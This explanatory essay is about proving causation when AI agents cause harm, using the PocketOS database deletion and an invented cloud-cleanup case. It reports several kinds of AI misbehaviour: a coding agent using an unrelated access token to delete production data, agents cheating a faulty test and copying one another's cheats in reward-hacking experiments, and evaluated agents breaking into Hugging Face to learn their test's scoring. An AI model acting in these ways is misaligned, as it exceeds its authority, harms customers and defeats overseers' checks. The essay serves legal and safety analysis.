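# Proving What Would Have Happened Without an AI Agent's Action: Evidence, Presumptions and the Burden of Proof

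## The question a court has to answer

In a civil claim for compensation, the claimant usually has to prove that the defendant's conduct caused the harm. Courts decide this by comparing what happened with a counterfactual, which is what would have happened had one stated thing been different. Nobody has observed the counterfactual, so the parties must argue for it from evidence. Courts have long experience of such arguments about drivers, doctors and manufacturers, but less about AI agents, which work fast, often with nobody watching, inside computer systems that other people are changing at the same time.

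An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking a series of actions through software tools or machines. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) compares two requests. A user who asks a language model to draft an email reads the draft and decides whether to send it, but a user who tells an agent to book the cheapest flight to a conference may find that it has searched several airlines, entered the card details and paid without further input. The agent takes many steps between the instruction and the result, and some may change things the user never asked it to touch. A side effect is a change that an agent causes but that was not part of its task.

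On 24 April 2026, a coding agent caused a severe data loss at PocketOS, a small company whose software runs bookings for car-rental firms. The founder, Jer Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent was doing routine work in a staging environment, a test copy of the live system, when it met a credential mismatch. It looked for an access token, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to send the cloud provider, Railway, a single command that deleted the storage volume holding the live database and its backups. PocketOS fell back on a three-month-old copy, and the next morning rental firms had customers at the counter and no record of who they were.

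The loss was smaller than it looked that weekend. Railway recovered all the data, as Abdelwahab reported for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Wilk Auslander's *AI and the Law* attributes the recovery to disaster backups that the agent had not reached. The remaining loss was an outage, which *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) puts at more than 30 hours, and a day or more of rebuilding bookings by hand from payment records, calendars and emails.

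Crane and Railway both say that the agent sent the command, which proves that it acted but not that its action changed the outcome. An agent can delete something that was about to disappear anyway, or something that a technician could have restored within the hour. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent also produced a list of the safety rules it had broken. That list is at most evidence of how carefully the agent acted, and does not show what would otherwise have happened to the database.

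### The but-for test and the burden of proof

Courts mostly use the but-for test, under which conduct is a cause of harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. *Causation in the Restatement (Third) of Torts* (Robertson, 2009) illustrates the test with an everyday example. Someone who drops a shoe and asks "Did I wake you?" wants to know whether the other person would otherwise have stayed asleep. In one of the paper's legal examples, a man hurts himself with a product and sues the manufacturer for omitting a warning, but admits that he would not have read one. He will probably lose, however careless the manufacturer was. In another, a speeding driver hits a pedestrian and argues that nobody could have stopped in time even at a safe speed. Everyone agrees that the driver was speeding, but the jury still has to decide whether the speed made a difference.

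In *Bostock v. Clayton County*, a 2020 employment discrimination case, the U.S. Supreme Court described the but-for test as changing one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes, and added that events often have several but-for causes. The loss of PocketOS's database had at least three possible causes: the agent's command, a token with far more power than its purpose required, and a Railway interface that carried out deletions immediately. Railway's dashboard already gave customers 48 hours to undo the same deletion, and the company has since added that delay to the interface the agent used. If any one of the three had been absent, the database would probably have survived or been restored quickly.

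The burden of proof is the duty to prove a fact, and it decides who loses if the fact stays unproved. For causation, it normally falls on the claimant. The standard of proof is how probable a fact must be to count as proved, which in most common-law civil cases means more than 50 percent. In the House of Lords' *In re B (Children)* (2008), Lord Hoffmann wrote that the law "operates a binary system in which the only values are 0 and 1". If the party with the burden leaves the court in doubt, the value is 0 and the court treats the fact as not having happened. Lord Hoffmann was discussing past events in a child-protection case, not counterfactuals, but Robertson describes the same threshold for counterfactuals and says that the claimant must show the injury probably would not have happened. Statisticians call the probability that must exceed one half the "probability of necessity". It is the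 probability that the harm would not have occurred without the action, given that both occurred.

These rules still apply to AI in England, according to the July 2026 statement on AI harms by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT). The Taskforce is an industry-led body whose statements on English law and new technology influence courts but do not bind them. Whittaker, a member of the expert group that supported the drafting, reports in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that the Taskforce sees no particular difficulty in applying the but-for test to AI in general. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) puts more emphasis on the exceptions, where the evidence will not show what would have happened because nobody can recover the reasoning between an AI system's input and its output. According to Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026), the Taskforce expects experts to supply some of this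 missing evidence by experiment, for instance by reviewing the prompts and generating different scenarios to test how the system arrived at its output.

Section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code bars a defendant who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still present evidence on causation, so it can still argue that the harm would have happened without the AI's action.

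### An invented example

In an invented case, Firm A stores order data for Firm B, an online shop. A tells an AI agent to cut A's cloud bill, and the agent deletes a storage volume that holds B's order data. The shop is offline for three days. It normally takes 100 orders a day at a margin of 50 euros each, so B claims 3 × 100 × 50 = 15,000 euros.

A admits that its agent deleted the volume, but says that one of its employees had a ticket (a written work order) to delete the same volume that afternoon. A also says that an unrelated outage would have closed B's shop on day two anyway.

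The ticket bears on whether the agent caused the loss at all. Suppose the employee would have carried out the ticket, and the shop would still have gone down for three days, starting a few hours later. Then the agent's action left B hardly worse off, and B recovers little or nothing on a plain application of the but-for test. The employee would be a redundant cause, a second cause that would have produced the same harm without the first.

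B can answer that a ticket is only a plan. The employee might have looked inside the volume, seen live orders and stopped, or copied the data first, or never carried out the plan. If the court puts the chance that the employee would have destroyed the data at 40 percent, B has proved causation, and the ordinary rule does not reduce B's damages by 40 percent. If the court puts the chance at 60 percent, B gets nothing. B carries this burden even though A employs the person with the ticket and keeps the agent's logs. Courts can sometimes correct this imbalance with presumptions, which treat one fact as proved once a party has shown another.

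The outage affects the size of the loss. If the court rejects the ticket argument but accepts that the shop would have been closed for all of day two, the agent is still responsible for the lost sales on days one and three, and the claim falls to 10,000 euros. Common-law courts usually want firmer proof that the defendant caused some loss than of how large the loss was, so once B has shown that it lost sales because of the agent, a reasonable estimate of the amount will normally do. But 100 orders a day is an average, and day three may have been slow. Some customers who found the shop closed may also have come back on day four and bought the same goods, in which case B lost nothing on them. Such estimates can change greatly. At PocketOS, Crane counted three months of reservations as gone on the Saturday, but the data was back by the Monday.

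Even a complete record of the agent's reasoning would not settle either of A's replies, because one depends on what an employee would have done that afternoon and the other on an outage unrelated to the agent. Much of the missing evidence in a case like this concerns the people and systems around the agent, though opaque AI reasoning is also a legitimate concern.

A may also have a purely legal reply. English negligence law generally allows a claim for pure economic loss, such as lost profit without injury or property damage, only where the defendant assumed responsibility towards the claimant. Firms that store each other's data usually have a contract, which may settle who pays. The example assumes that A owed B a duty to look after the data and leaves only causation and the amount of the loss in dispute.

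### Three meanings of "without the agent's action"

The phrase "without the agent's action" has at least three readings. Even if a court changes only one thing at a time, as it should, it has to choose which thing to change and what to replace it with. The resulting alternative world is the baseline, and A's ticket argument is stronger under some baselines than others.

A court could imagine that A never deployed an agent. Somebody at A would have gone through the cloud bill by hand, and the ticket suggests that somebody already was. This no-deployment baseline favors A.

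The court could instead suppose that the agent was running but did nothing at the moment of the deletion. This inaction baseline needs a time limit. An agent repeatedly acts, looks at the result and chooses again, so if it skips one step while the bill is still too high, it may delete the same volume a minute later. The court has to say whether the agent does nothing for one step or for the rest of the run, though the employee's ticket is still pending in both cases.

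On the third reading, the baseline is a careful agent doing the task. It checks whether anything is using the volume, finds B's orders and asks a person before deleting. That person now knows what the volume holds, and may well cancel the ticket too. A's best argument could then fail, because the check that would have stopped the agent would probably have stopped the employee as well.

The baseline depends largely on the kind of claim. A negligence claim uses the careful baseline. Robertson's steps are to identify the injury, identify the careless conduct, imagine that conduct corrected just enough to be careful with nothing else changed, and ask whether the injury would probably still have happened. An AI system is not a legal person in English law, so the conduct to correct is A's own, such as the permissions it gave the agent or the lack of an approval step for deletions. "A careful agent"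 is therefore shorthand for an agent run by a careful firm. Such an agent could still have made the deletion, because A might have required approval for every deletion and a busy employee might have approved this one without reading it.

What a careful firm could have done is disputed. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular operations or environments. Abdelwahab replied that Railway did offer tokens limited to a single project or environment, but conceded that the process for creating tokens did not make this choice obvious. If Crane is right, a careful customer who needed a token would have had an equally dangerous one, though perhaps not in a file where an agent could find it. If Abdelwahab is right, a careful customer might have chosen a narrower token, and the deletion might have failed.

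Shavell (2024), in *An Alternative to the Basic Causal Requirement for Liability*, argues that the careful baseline makes causation too hard for claimants to prove. It can be hard to show that an accident would not have happened if a speeding driver had kept to the limit, and if claims fail for that reason, the law deters carelessness less. Shavell proposes changing the law so that courts ask instead whether the harm would have occurred if the driver had not been driving at all. For an AI agent, this is the no-deployment baseline. It would not always help the claimant. The accident would almost certainly not have happened without the driver, but without A's agent, the employee with the ticket would still have been there and might have caused the same harm.

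In a product-defect claim, the court also replaces the agent with a better one, but it corrects the product rather than the conduct of the firm using it. If the defect is that the agent deletes volumes without checking for live data, the court imagines an agent that does check, but assumes A's permissions were as loose as they actually were. B would struggle to bring such a claim under England's strict-liability regime. Mills & Reeve report the Taskforce's view that the Consumer Protection Act 1987 is unlikely to reach pure software. Enyo Law describe the damage the Act covers as death, personal injury and damage to private property, which leaves out a shop's order data.

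In cases of unauthorised access, the inaction baseline fits best. Suppose A's agent reached the volume with a token meant for something else, as the PocketOS agent did, and B complains that the agent had no permission to use that token. Using it carefully would still have been unauthorised, so the court asks what would have happened if the agent had not used it. If A had no right to run an agent on that system at all, the wrong began with the deployment, and the no-deployment baseline fits better.

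Researchers who study side effects in AI use an inaction baseline too. In one common design, they train an agent with a penalty that grows with the difference between the state after its action and the state that would have followed if it had done nothing. They compute the do-nothing state from a model of the environment, often a small simulated world whose rules they wrote. A court has no such model of A's cloud account, the employee with the ticket and B's customers. If one side builds a model, the other can dispute it, and B still has to prove that its shop would have stayed open.

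## Defining the world without the action

The judge in B's case can start reasoning about the world without the deletion from a short list of cause-and-effect rules, without a full simulation of A's cloud account, as long as both sides can see and challenge the rules. The computer scientist Judea Pearl built his theory of counterfactuals on such lists, which he calls structural causal models. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) describes some variables in these models as background conditions that come from outside the model. Every other variable has an equation that gives its value from the values of its causes.

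A small model of the invented case has three background conditions: whether the employee's ticket is open, whether the employee would look inside the volume before deleting it, and whether the unrelated outage happens on day two. The rules are these:

- The agent deletes the volume in the morning.
- The employee deletes the volume in the afternoon if the ticket is open, the volume still exists and the employee does not look inside.
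- B loses its data if either of them deletes the volume.
- Losing the data closes the shop for three days, and the outage closes it on day two.

### Pearl's three steps

Pearl (2019), in *Sufficient Causes*, works out a counterfactual in three steps: abduction, action and prediction.

Abduction means inferring the background conditions from what happened. Suppose outages like the one on day two occur on one day in a hundred, so a forecaster would have given B's shop a 99 percent chance of having no outage that day. The outage did happen, and the agent had nothing to do with it, so the world without the deletion includes the outage too. Pearl gives the example of someone who bets on a fair coin and wins. Both guesses had the same odds before the toss, but the winner can safely say afterward that the other guess would have lost.

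It is harder to prove what the employee would have done. The ticket system shows that the ticket was open, but nothing that happened that day shows whether the employee would have looked inside the volume, because the agent deleted it first. The court has to rely on indirect evidence, such as how the employee handled earlier tickets. Suppose it finds a 40 percent chance that the employee would have deleted the volume without looking inside.

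In the action step, the court replaces the rule for the agent with "the agent does not delete the volume" and changes nothing else. It does not ask why the agent did not delete it. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) describes a rival approach that keeps all the rules and explains the difference by changing the background conditions. On that approach, perhaps the agent would have left the volume in place only if the volume had been visibly in use, and then the employee might have left it in place too. Pearl's version is closer to Robertson's instruction to correct the defendant's conduct and change nothing else. Under the careful baseline, the court replaces a different rule, so that A's agent must ask a person before deleting, and any warning to the employee follows from that change.

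Prediction means using the rules to work out what would have happened without the agent's deletion. There is a 40 percent chance that the employee would have deleted the volume that afternoon and the shop would have closed for three days anyway. There is a 60 percent chance that the data would have survived and the shop would have closed only on day two. That 60 percent chance is enough for B to prove the lost sales of days one and three.

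The parties will mostly argue about the rules, since the arithmetic is easy. A textbook on machine learning, *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), warns that the answer depends strongly on the details of the model, including how the background conditions enter it. A's lawyer might object that the model ignores careless employees who look inside a volume and delete it anyway, while B's lawyer might want a rule for employees who copy the data first. More data may not settle the argument. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* proves that data of one kind, such as experimental results, are virtually never enough to answer all questions of a higher kind, such as counterfactuals.

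### The probability of necessity

Suppose B can say little about the employee but has statistics on many similar accounts. Over a year, 30 percent of accounts with the agent lose data, compared with 10 percent of those without it. B's account had the agent and lost data. The probability that it would have kept its data without the agent is called the probability of necessity, which Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, write as P(y′ₓ′ | x, y), where x means having the agent, y means losing data, and a prime means "not".

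The two rates do not fix this number, because nobody can observe the same account both with and without the agent. Here are two ways in which 100 accounts could produce exactly the same rates:

| | Lose data either way | Lose data only with the agent | Lose data only without the agent | Keep data either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent only destroys data | 10 | 20 | 0 | 70 |
| The agent also rescues data | 0 | 30 | 10 | 60 |

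In both rows, 30 accounts lose data with the agent and 10 lose data without it. In the top row, 20 of the 30 accounts that lost data, or two thirds, would have kept it without the agent. In the bottom row, all 30 would have kept it, but the agent also prevented data loss in 10 other accounts, perhaps by making backups that nobody else would have made. An experiment that recorded only how many accounts lost data could not distinguish the two rows, however large or well designed it was.

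Tian and Pearl turn this into general bounds. Write p for the rate of loss with the agent and q for the rate without it. If there is no confounding, meaning that nothing else influences both which accounts have the agent and which lose data, then

(p − q) / p ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(p, 1 − q) / p,

with a lower bound of zero if q is larger than p. Here the lower bound is (0.30 − 0.10) / 0.30, or two thirds, and the upper bound is 0.30 / 0.30, or 1. The upper bound falls below 1 only when losses are common. With rates of 80 and 40 percent, for instance, the range runs from 0.5 to 0.75. Tian and Pearl prove that nobody can narrow these bounds without further assumptions or data. Shu and Li (2026), in *Unified Sharp Bounds on Probabilities of Causation*, have now proved the best possible bounds for causes and outcomes with more than two values, which would cover a case where an account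 can lose none, some or all of its data.

The lower bound is exact if the agent never prevents a loss, as in the top row of the table. Statisticians call this assumption monotonicity. It may be reasonable for a poison but is doubtful for an agent that sometimes makes backups or stops a colleague's mistake. Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017), in *The Probability of Causation*, point out that data can refute the assumption by showing that exposed people do better on average, but can hardly ever confirm it.

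Surprisingly, dropping the assumption that the agent never rescues data can help the claimant. Suppose 30 percent of accounts lose data with the agent and 18 percent without it. If the agent never rescues data, the probability of necessity is exactly 12/30, or 40 percent, and B loses. But if the agent rescues data for 4 other customers in every 100, it must also destroy data in 16 accounts that would otherwise have kept it, to produce the same rates. The probability is then 16/30, or 53 percent, and B wins.

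Confounding matters just as much. If firms give agents their messiest accounts, those accounts will lose more data whatever the agent does. Tian and Pearl use an invented drug lawsuit to show how a second source of data can help. In a randomised trial, 16 in 1,000 patients die with the drug and 14 in 1,000 without it, which suggests that the drug was necessary for only 12.5 percent of the deaths among users. When patients choose for themselves, half take the drug, and 2 in 1,000 of those who take it die, compared with 28 in 1,000 of those who don't. Overall, 15 in 1,000 of these patients die, but the trial shows that only 14 in 1,000 would die if nobody took the drug, so the drug kills at least 1 in 1,000. Since only 1 in 1,000 of all patients both take the drug and die, every one of them would have lived without it.

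Tian and Pearl's numbers are hypothetical, and in real data a gap of one death in 1,000 could easily be due to chance. But both kinds of data may exist for AI agents, because a developer can run a randomised trial and its customers' records show what happens when firms choose where to use the agent.

### A doubled risk and a single case

The relative risk is the rate with the agent divided by the rate without it, so B's figure is 3. The lower bound on the probability of necessity is 1 minus the reciprocal of the relative risk, so it exceeds one half when the relative risk exceeds 2. This supports the rule, which Tian and Pearl report courts have often used, that a doubled risk meets the "more likely than not" standard. If there is no confounding, claimants can safely rely on the rule, because the true probability is at least as high as the bound.

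A relative risk below 2 does not prove that the probability of causation is below one half, though some defendants may argue that it does. At a relative risk of 1.5, the probability is at least one third and might be close to 1. Neither side has then shown where the probability lies, and B loses because it carries the burden of proof. Dawid and colleagues express sympathy for a judge whose best available evidence places the probability between 0.4 and 0.8.

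Sampling error adds to the uncertainty. *Causality and Association* (2007) describes a stricter proposal that requires the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval to exceed 2. If B's statistics come from 100 accounts with the agent and 100 without, the interval runs from about 1.6 to 5.8 and B fails. With the same two rates but 1,000 accounts in each group, the lower end is about 2.4 and B passes.

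The statistics can also miss harm that the agent merely brought forward. According to *Causal inference based on counterfactuals*, courts count something as a cause if the outcome would otherwise have happened later or not at all. Suppose an agent deletes in January an account that an employee would have deleted in June. Annual figures would show one lost account with or without the agent, so this case adds nothing to the excess. *Causality and Association* notes that this biases the relative risk in favour of the defendant. In a claim like B's, where the employee would have acted a few hours later, the claimant would recover little money even if the agent counted as a cause in this sense.

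A different objection is that group rates do not show what happened to one claimant. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) discusses a case in which more than 3,000 women sued Pfizer, claiming that its cholesterol drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The women had to prove both that Lipitor can cause diabetes and that it had caused theirs. The court found the first point arguable only at the highest dose, and the second unproved in the two test cases it examined.

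In a case about smoking and lung cancer, South Korea's Supreme Court held that a higher rate of disease among smokers does not necessarily show that smoking caused a particular smoker's cancer, as long as other risk factors might be involved. Broadbent (2015), in *Epidemiological evidence in law*, replies that the court confused proving that causation is probable with proving that it is certain. If smokers get lung cancer 20 times as often as others, then out of 20 smokers with the disease, about one would have had it anyway. For a typical smoker with lung cancer, the probability that smoking was the cause is therefore at least 95 percent. Broadbent is right about the standard of proof, but the argument holds only if the claimant is typical and no other evidence weighs against smoking as the cause.

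B's volume had an open deletion ticket, which makes B atypical. Suppose 10 in every 100 accounts have such a ticket. Of those 10, 8 lose data without the agent and 9 lose data with it. Of the other 90, 2 lose data without the agent and 21 with it. The totals are still 10 and 30, so the overall relative risk is still 3. But for accounts with a ticket, the probability of necessity is only between 11 and 22 percent, so B's claim would fail. For accounts without a ticket, it is at least 90 percent.

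Dawid and colleagues give a similar example, in which the rate doubles overall but rises fivefold in one half of the population and falls by half in the other. They also show that data on the steps between cause and effect can narrow the range. In one example, this data lowers the upper bound from 1 to 0.76 but leaves the lower bound at 0.6. Agents record many intermediate steps, so such data could be useful, though in examples like this it mainly helps defendants.

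### When another cause would have been enough

So far the employee's deletion has been only a possibility. Now suppose A proves beyond doubt that the employee would have deleted the volume that afternoon without looking. Under the but-for test, the agent did not cause the loss of the data, because B would have lost it within hours anyway. The employee, who never touched the volume, did not cause it either. This result is odd, because everyone agrees that the agent deleted the data.

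Halpern illustrates the same problem with two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later, so under the but-for test, Suzy's throw did not cause the breakage. Philosophers call this pre-emption.

The legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test avoids the problem. It treats something as a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions that actually existed and were together sufficient for the result. The agent's deletion was a cause because the deletion and the lack of another copy were together sufficient for the loss of B's data, and the lack of another copy would not have been sufficient alone. The employee's ticket belongs to no such set, since it could have destroyed the data only through a deletion that never took place.

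The Halpern-Pearl definition of actual cause reaches the same result by a different method. In Halpern's 2015 version, a court may hold chosen facts as they actually were and then apply the but-for test. In reality, the employee did not delete the volume. If the court holds that fact fixed and removes the agent's deletion, the data survives, so the agent's deletion is a cause. The ticket is not a cause, because the loss does not depend on it whichever facts the court holds fixed.

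The outage on day two is a different kind of redundant cause, because it really happened. On that day the shop had no data and no working connection, and either was enough to close it. Removing only the deletion or only the outage leaves the shop closed, so neither caused the closure under the but-for test. The NESS test counts both as causes, because each was a necessary part of a set of conditions that was enough to close the shop. Halpern gives the parallel example of a forest that burns after lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match, either of which would have been enough. The 2001 and 2005 versions of the Halpern-Pearl definition count each as a cause. The 2015 version counts the two together as the cause and each as part of it.

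In *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, Halpern (2008) compares an earlier Halpern-Pearl definition of causation with a version of the NESS test and finds that they agree on all the examples Halpern and Pearl had considered. For a court, choosing between these two alternatives therefore probably matters less than moving from the but-for test to either of them.

Lawyers could still exploit the choice of variables. In the forest example, Halpern adds a variable for "the match alone caused the fire", which was false in reality. Holding it false makes the lightning the only cause, and the match is no longer even part of a cause. B's lawyer could add a variable for "the outage alone closed the shop" and make the deletion the only cause of the closure on day two. A's lawyer could add one for "the deletion alone closed the shop" and blame only the outage. Halpern defends this flexibility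 by saying that the choice of variables shows which differences people care about, but in a lawsuit the parties often disagree about exactly that. He also says he knows no convincing way to argue that any definition is the right one.

A court can treat the deletion as a cause without having to award 5,000 euros for day two, when B would have sold nothing anyway. Special legal rules may apply when there are several wrongdoers.

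### One action, one agent or the whole group

A court also has to decide how much of the agent's conduct to remove. If it removes only one deletion command and the agent would have repeated it, the second attempt becomes a redundant cause, and A could argue that the first made no difference. Removing the agent for the whole run blocks that argument and leaves only the employee as another possible cause.

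Removing one step at a time can also assign more than 100% of the blame. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) represents an agent's run as a structural causal model and considers failures that need two bad steps. Doing either step properly would have prevented the failure, so each step appears to deserve all the blame. Shah averages each step's effect over different combinations of the other steps, which gives the step's Shapley value. In a test where both steps were necessary, their values were 0.44 and 0.45. These values help an engineer decide what to fix, but a court does not need to divide causation this way. As Dawid and colleagues note, the probabilities for different causes can add up to more than 1.

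Suppose next that A had given the clean-up to several agents, any one of which would have deleted the volume if the others had not. The data would still be lost if one agent were removed from the hypothetical, but it would survive if all of them were removed, unless the employee deleted it. If A ran every agent, A would have a poor excuse in saying that another of them would have done the same damage. The case is harder when the agents belong to different companies. On the website of the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Srinivasan describes one company's agent handing work to a second company's agent, which calls a third company's agent, without any person choosing that combination. If nobody recorded what passed between them, the claimant may be unable to show which agent caused the harm. Groups can also be very large. Hundreds of agents took part in the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging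 Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

In a group, removing one agent can also change what the others do. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test. The agents could pass it only by cheating, which their instructions forbade. In one experiment, Vaid planted one cheater in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, where every agent could see the latest code of its six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

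These figures probably overstate one neighbour's influence. Every network had a planted cheater, and after the first round the agents' own choices largely determined who had a cheating neighbour. Agents in the same part of a network might also cheat for a shared reason, such as seeing the same honest attempts fail.

Another of Vaid's experiments is a better guide because it controlled what each agent saw. With no cheat in the team's shared record, 44 percent of agents running the model GPT-5.6 Luna cheated (the match with the earlier figure is a coincidence). With one cheat that the record marked as accepted, 96 percent did. Tian and Pearl's bounds put the probability that an agent that cheated after seeing the accepted cheat would otherwise have stayed honest at between 54 and 58 percent. That is just over the legal threshold of one half, but with only 78 agents in each group, the true figure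 could well be below it. For the older GPT-4.1, where the rates were 9 and 86 percent, the lower bound is about 90 percent. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, even when the record showed an accepted cheat.

If a court removes one agent from such a group, it therefore has to let the others react in the prediction step. Holding their actions fixed would give the wrong answer about how much harm would have remained, although the Halpern-Pearl definition allows it for deciding what counts as a cause.

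The court also has to specify what replaces the removed agent. When Vaid gave agents in teams of 256 an empty record, 2 of 159 cheated. When agents instead saw six honest teammates fail the faulty test, 14 percent cheated, although nobody had shown them how. So there may be less cheating in a world where the cheater never existed than in one where an honest agent tried the same task and failed. Cheating also depends on the task. On a second problem in the network experiment, none of the agents copied the planted cheater.

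## What an agent's records must contain

In B's case, most of the evidence about the agent will come from its trajectory, the ordered record of its inputs, decisions, actions and results in one run. Yao wants courts to treat this record as the main evidence in claims about agents because it can show the step at which the agent left its authorised task. Yao would also make detailed logging part of the developer's duty of care.

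A log can prove what happened without showing what would have happened under different conditions. Suppose A's log shows that the agent successfully deleted the volume at 9:14. The entry does not show whether the agent would have stopped if a label on the volume had named B or if A had told it to ask before deleting anything, or whether it would have tried again after a refusal. An expert could test these possibilities by re-running the agent from just before the deletion with one thing changed, but ordinary logs rarely hold enough information for that.

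### Legal categories and relations

When the question is a legal one, an ordinary log may not even show what did happen. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, considers yes-or-no questions about specific events, such as whether protected data left a company's systems. By Janssen's criterion, a record can be used to answer such a question only if it sorts events into the categories that the law uses, which Janssen calls typing, and contains the relation on which the answer depends, for instance that one file came from another.

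One row of Janssen's table concerns whether an agent's delegated authority was valid when the agent used it. A log shows only that the agent used the authority, so the record would also need the grant, its scope and any revocation, all tied to the time of use. At PocketOS, a log entry showing that the token worked would prove that Railway's system accepted it, but not that PocketOS had authorised its agent to use the token for deletions.

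Janssen argues that a record needs both features, but that they are not enough, since a record can have both and still be incomplete or false. The argument rests on four worked examples, and Janssen has published a plan for testing it but no results. In the planned test, three panels of experts would judge the same cases, one from bare logs, one from logs with relations, and one from logs with relations and legal categories. If the panel with bare logs did about as well on questions about relations as the panel with the fullest records, the criterion would be wrong or trivial.

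A court also hears evidence from outside the log. An employee can testify that the volume held B's orders, and a contract can show what A allowed its agent to do. The criterion is therefore most useful as a list of facts that somebody has to supply, from the log or elsewhere. It covers only events that occurred, not what would have happened without the deletion.

### Twelve requirements

Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, works out what a record must contain for an investigator to measure a step's effect by re-running the agent. The resulting specification has four levels. L0 is what companies would file under the EU's AI Act, with logs as detailed as the developer chooses. At L1, an investigator can reconstruct the order of a run's steps. At L2, the investigator can change one step and re-run the agent with the same random choices as before. At L3, the findings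 should also survive an opponent's challenge.

Each level above L0 adds requirements to the one below:

| Requirement | What the record must hold | In the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| R1 (L1) | The run each step belongs to, its place in the order, and the step whose output it used | The deletion relied on an earlier list of volumes |
| R2 (L1) | The type of each step, such as a model's decision or a tool call | The deletion was a tool call |
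| R3 (L1) | The inputs and outputs of each step | The list itself, with any label naming B |
| R4 (L1) | A fixed rule for what counts as the outcome, with no AI judgment in it | Whether the volume still exists at midnight |
| R5 (L2) | The key from which the software derived each random choice | The number that made the agent delete instead of checking |
| R6 (L2) | The probability of each option | 70 percent for deleting, 30 percent for checking |
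| R7 (L2) | The model version, software and type of chip | The version A was using that morning |
| R8 (L2) | Whether each tool's effects are safe to repeat or possible to undo | Deletion is unsafe to repeat |
| R9 (L2) | What outside systems showed the agent, and when | The volume's traffic figures at 9:10 |
| R10 (L3) | The whole record, for as long as the technical documentation | B can still get the log if it sues years later |
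| R11 (L3) | Who holds which part, with a shared identifier | A has the agent's log and the cloud provider has the storage log |
| R12 (L3) | The direction of each measured effect, and how often a ratio of effects was undefined | Whether a step made deletion more or less likely |

R1 to R4 allow an investigator to rebuild the run. Under R3, the log may contain only a cryptographic hash of the contents, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, but somebody must still keep the contents. Without them, nobody can check a later account of what the agent saw.

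R5 to R7 cover the agent's choices, and R8 and R9 cover its surroundings. A replay must not delete a real volume again, so it has to stop at any tool marked as unsafe and record that it stopped. It must also show the agent the same outside information as in the original run. If B's orders have since moved to another volume, a replay against today's systems puts the agent in a different situation, and comparing the two runs reveals little about the agent.

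R10 and R11 keep the record available, and R12 guards against misleading summaries. Suppose that reading an old note directly lowered the probability of deletion by 10 percentage points, but also led to later steps that raised it by 40 points. The total effect is a 30-point increase, so the later steps account for 133 percent of it. A report that gave only this percentage would hide that the note's direct effect was to make deletion less likely.

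Mahale designed the specification to find which part of an AI system caused a decision, so even a complete L3 record may leave out the employee and the outage. R9 covers only what the agent read, so if the agent never opened the ticket system, its record will not include the ticket. B would have to get the ticket's history from A and the outage log from the cloud provider.

### Keeping the random choices

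Mahale considers the step from L1 to L2 the most important. Most monitoring tools already reach L1, according to Mahale, and the AI Act does not require L2. B's expert can use an L1 record to tell the court that the agent read the list of volumes and then deleted one, but needs an L2 record to add B's name to the list and see whether the agent still deletes the volume.

The result depends on chance, because a language model usually writes by calculating a probability for each possible next word and then drawing one at random. Suppose, to simplify, that A's agent had a 70 percent chance of deleting the volume and a 30 percent chance of checking it first. The software draws a number between 0 and 1, and the agent deletes the volume if the number is below 0.7. The number was 0.65, so the agent deleted the volume. B's expert re-runs the step with a label naming B, which lowers the chance of deletion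 to 60 percent. With the same number, 0.65, the agent checks first. So that morning, a label would have stopped the agent from deleting the volume without a check.

Now suppose nobody kept the number. The expert knows only that it was below 0.7, because the agent deleted the volume. Six sevenths of that range is also below 0.6, where the agent would have deleted the volume even with the label. The expert therefore has to tell the court that there is about an 86 percent chance the label would have made no difference. If B's claim depends on the missing label, B loses, although the original number would have proved B right.

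Nobody can record a random number after the software has discarded it, so Mahale says that R5 takes no extra effort at the design stage but is impossible to add later. If the software draws its numbers from one running sequence, adding a step to a replay changes the number used for every later choice. Mahale avoids this by calculating each number from a key that depends only on the run, the step and the replay attempt. A firm that rents its model from a developer cannot arrange this alone, because the developer's servers make the random choices. Even with the same numbers, a replay can diverge from the original run if the server does the calculations slightly differently.

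Nobody has tried the specification on a live deployment, and no developer has attempted to comply with it. Mahale tested the methods behind it on small artificial models, where the right answers were known in advance. So the list rests on reasoning about what a replay would need, and practice may show that some items are missing or unnecessary.

### What the Hugging Face records showed

The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face is a useful test of what real records can establish. The agents responsible were taking part in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation. Hugging Face was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected customer or partner data when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. It later reconstructed about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July and sorted them into about 6,280 clusters (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging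 Face*). Fortune (2026) reported that most of the actions failed.

Hugging Face also used the reconstruction to determine that the agents had accessed five customer datasets and no other customer content, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

Hugging Face described the attacker as a single agent and believed it wanted to steal the answers to its test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had been in contact and that some 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored, not stealing answers. METR, which evaluates AI models, had access to about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, as well as more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another.

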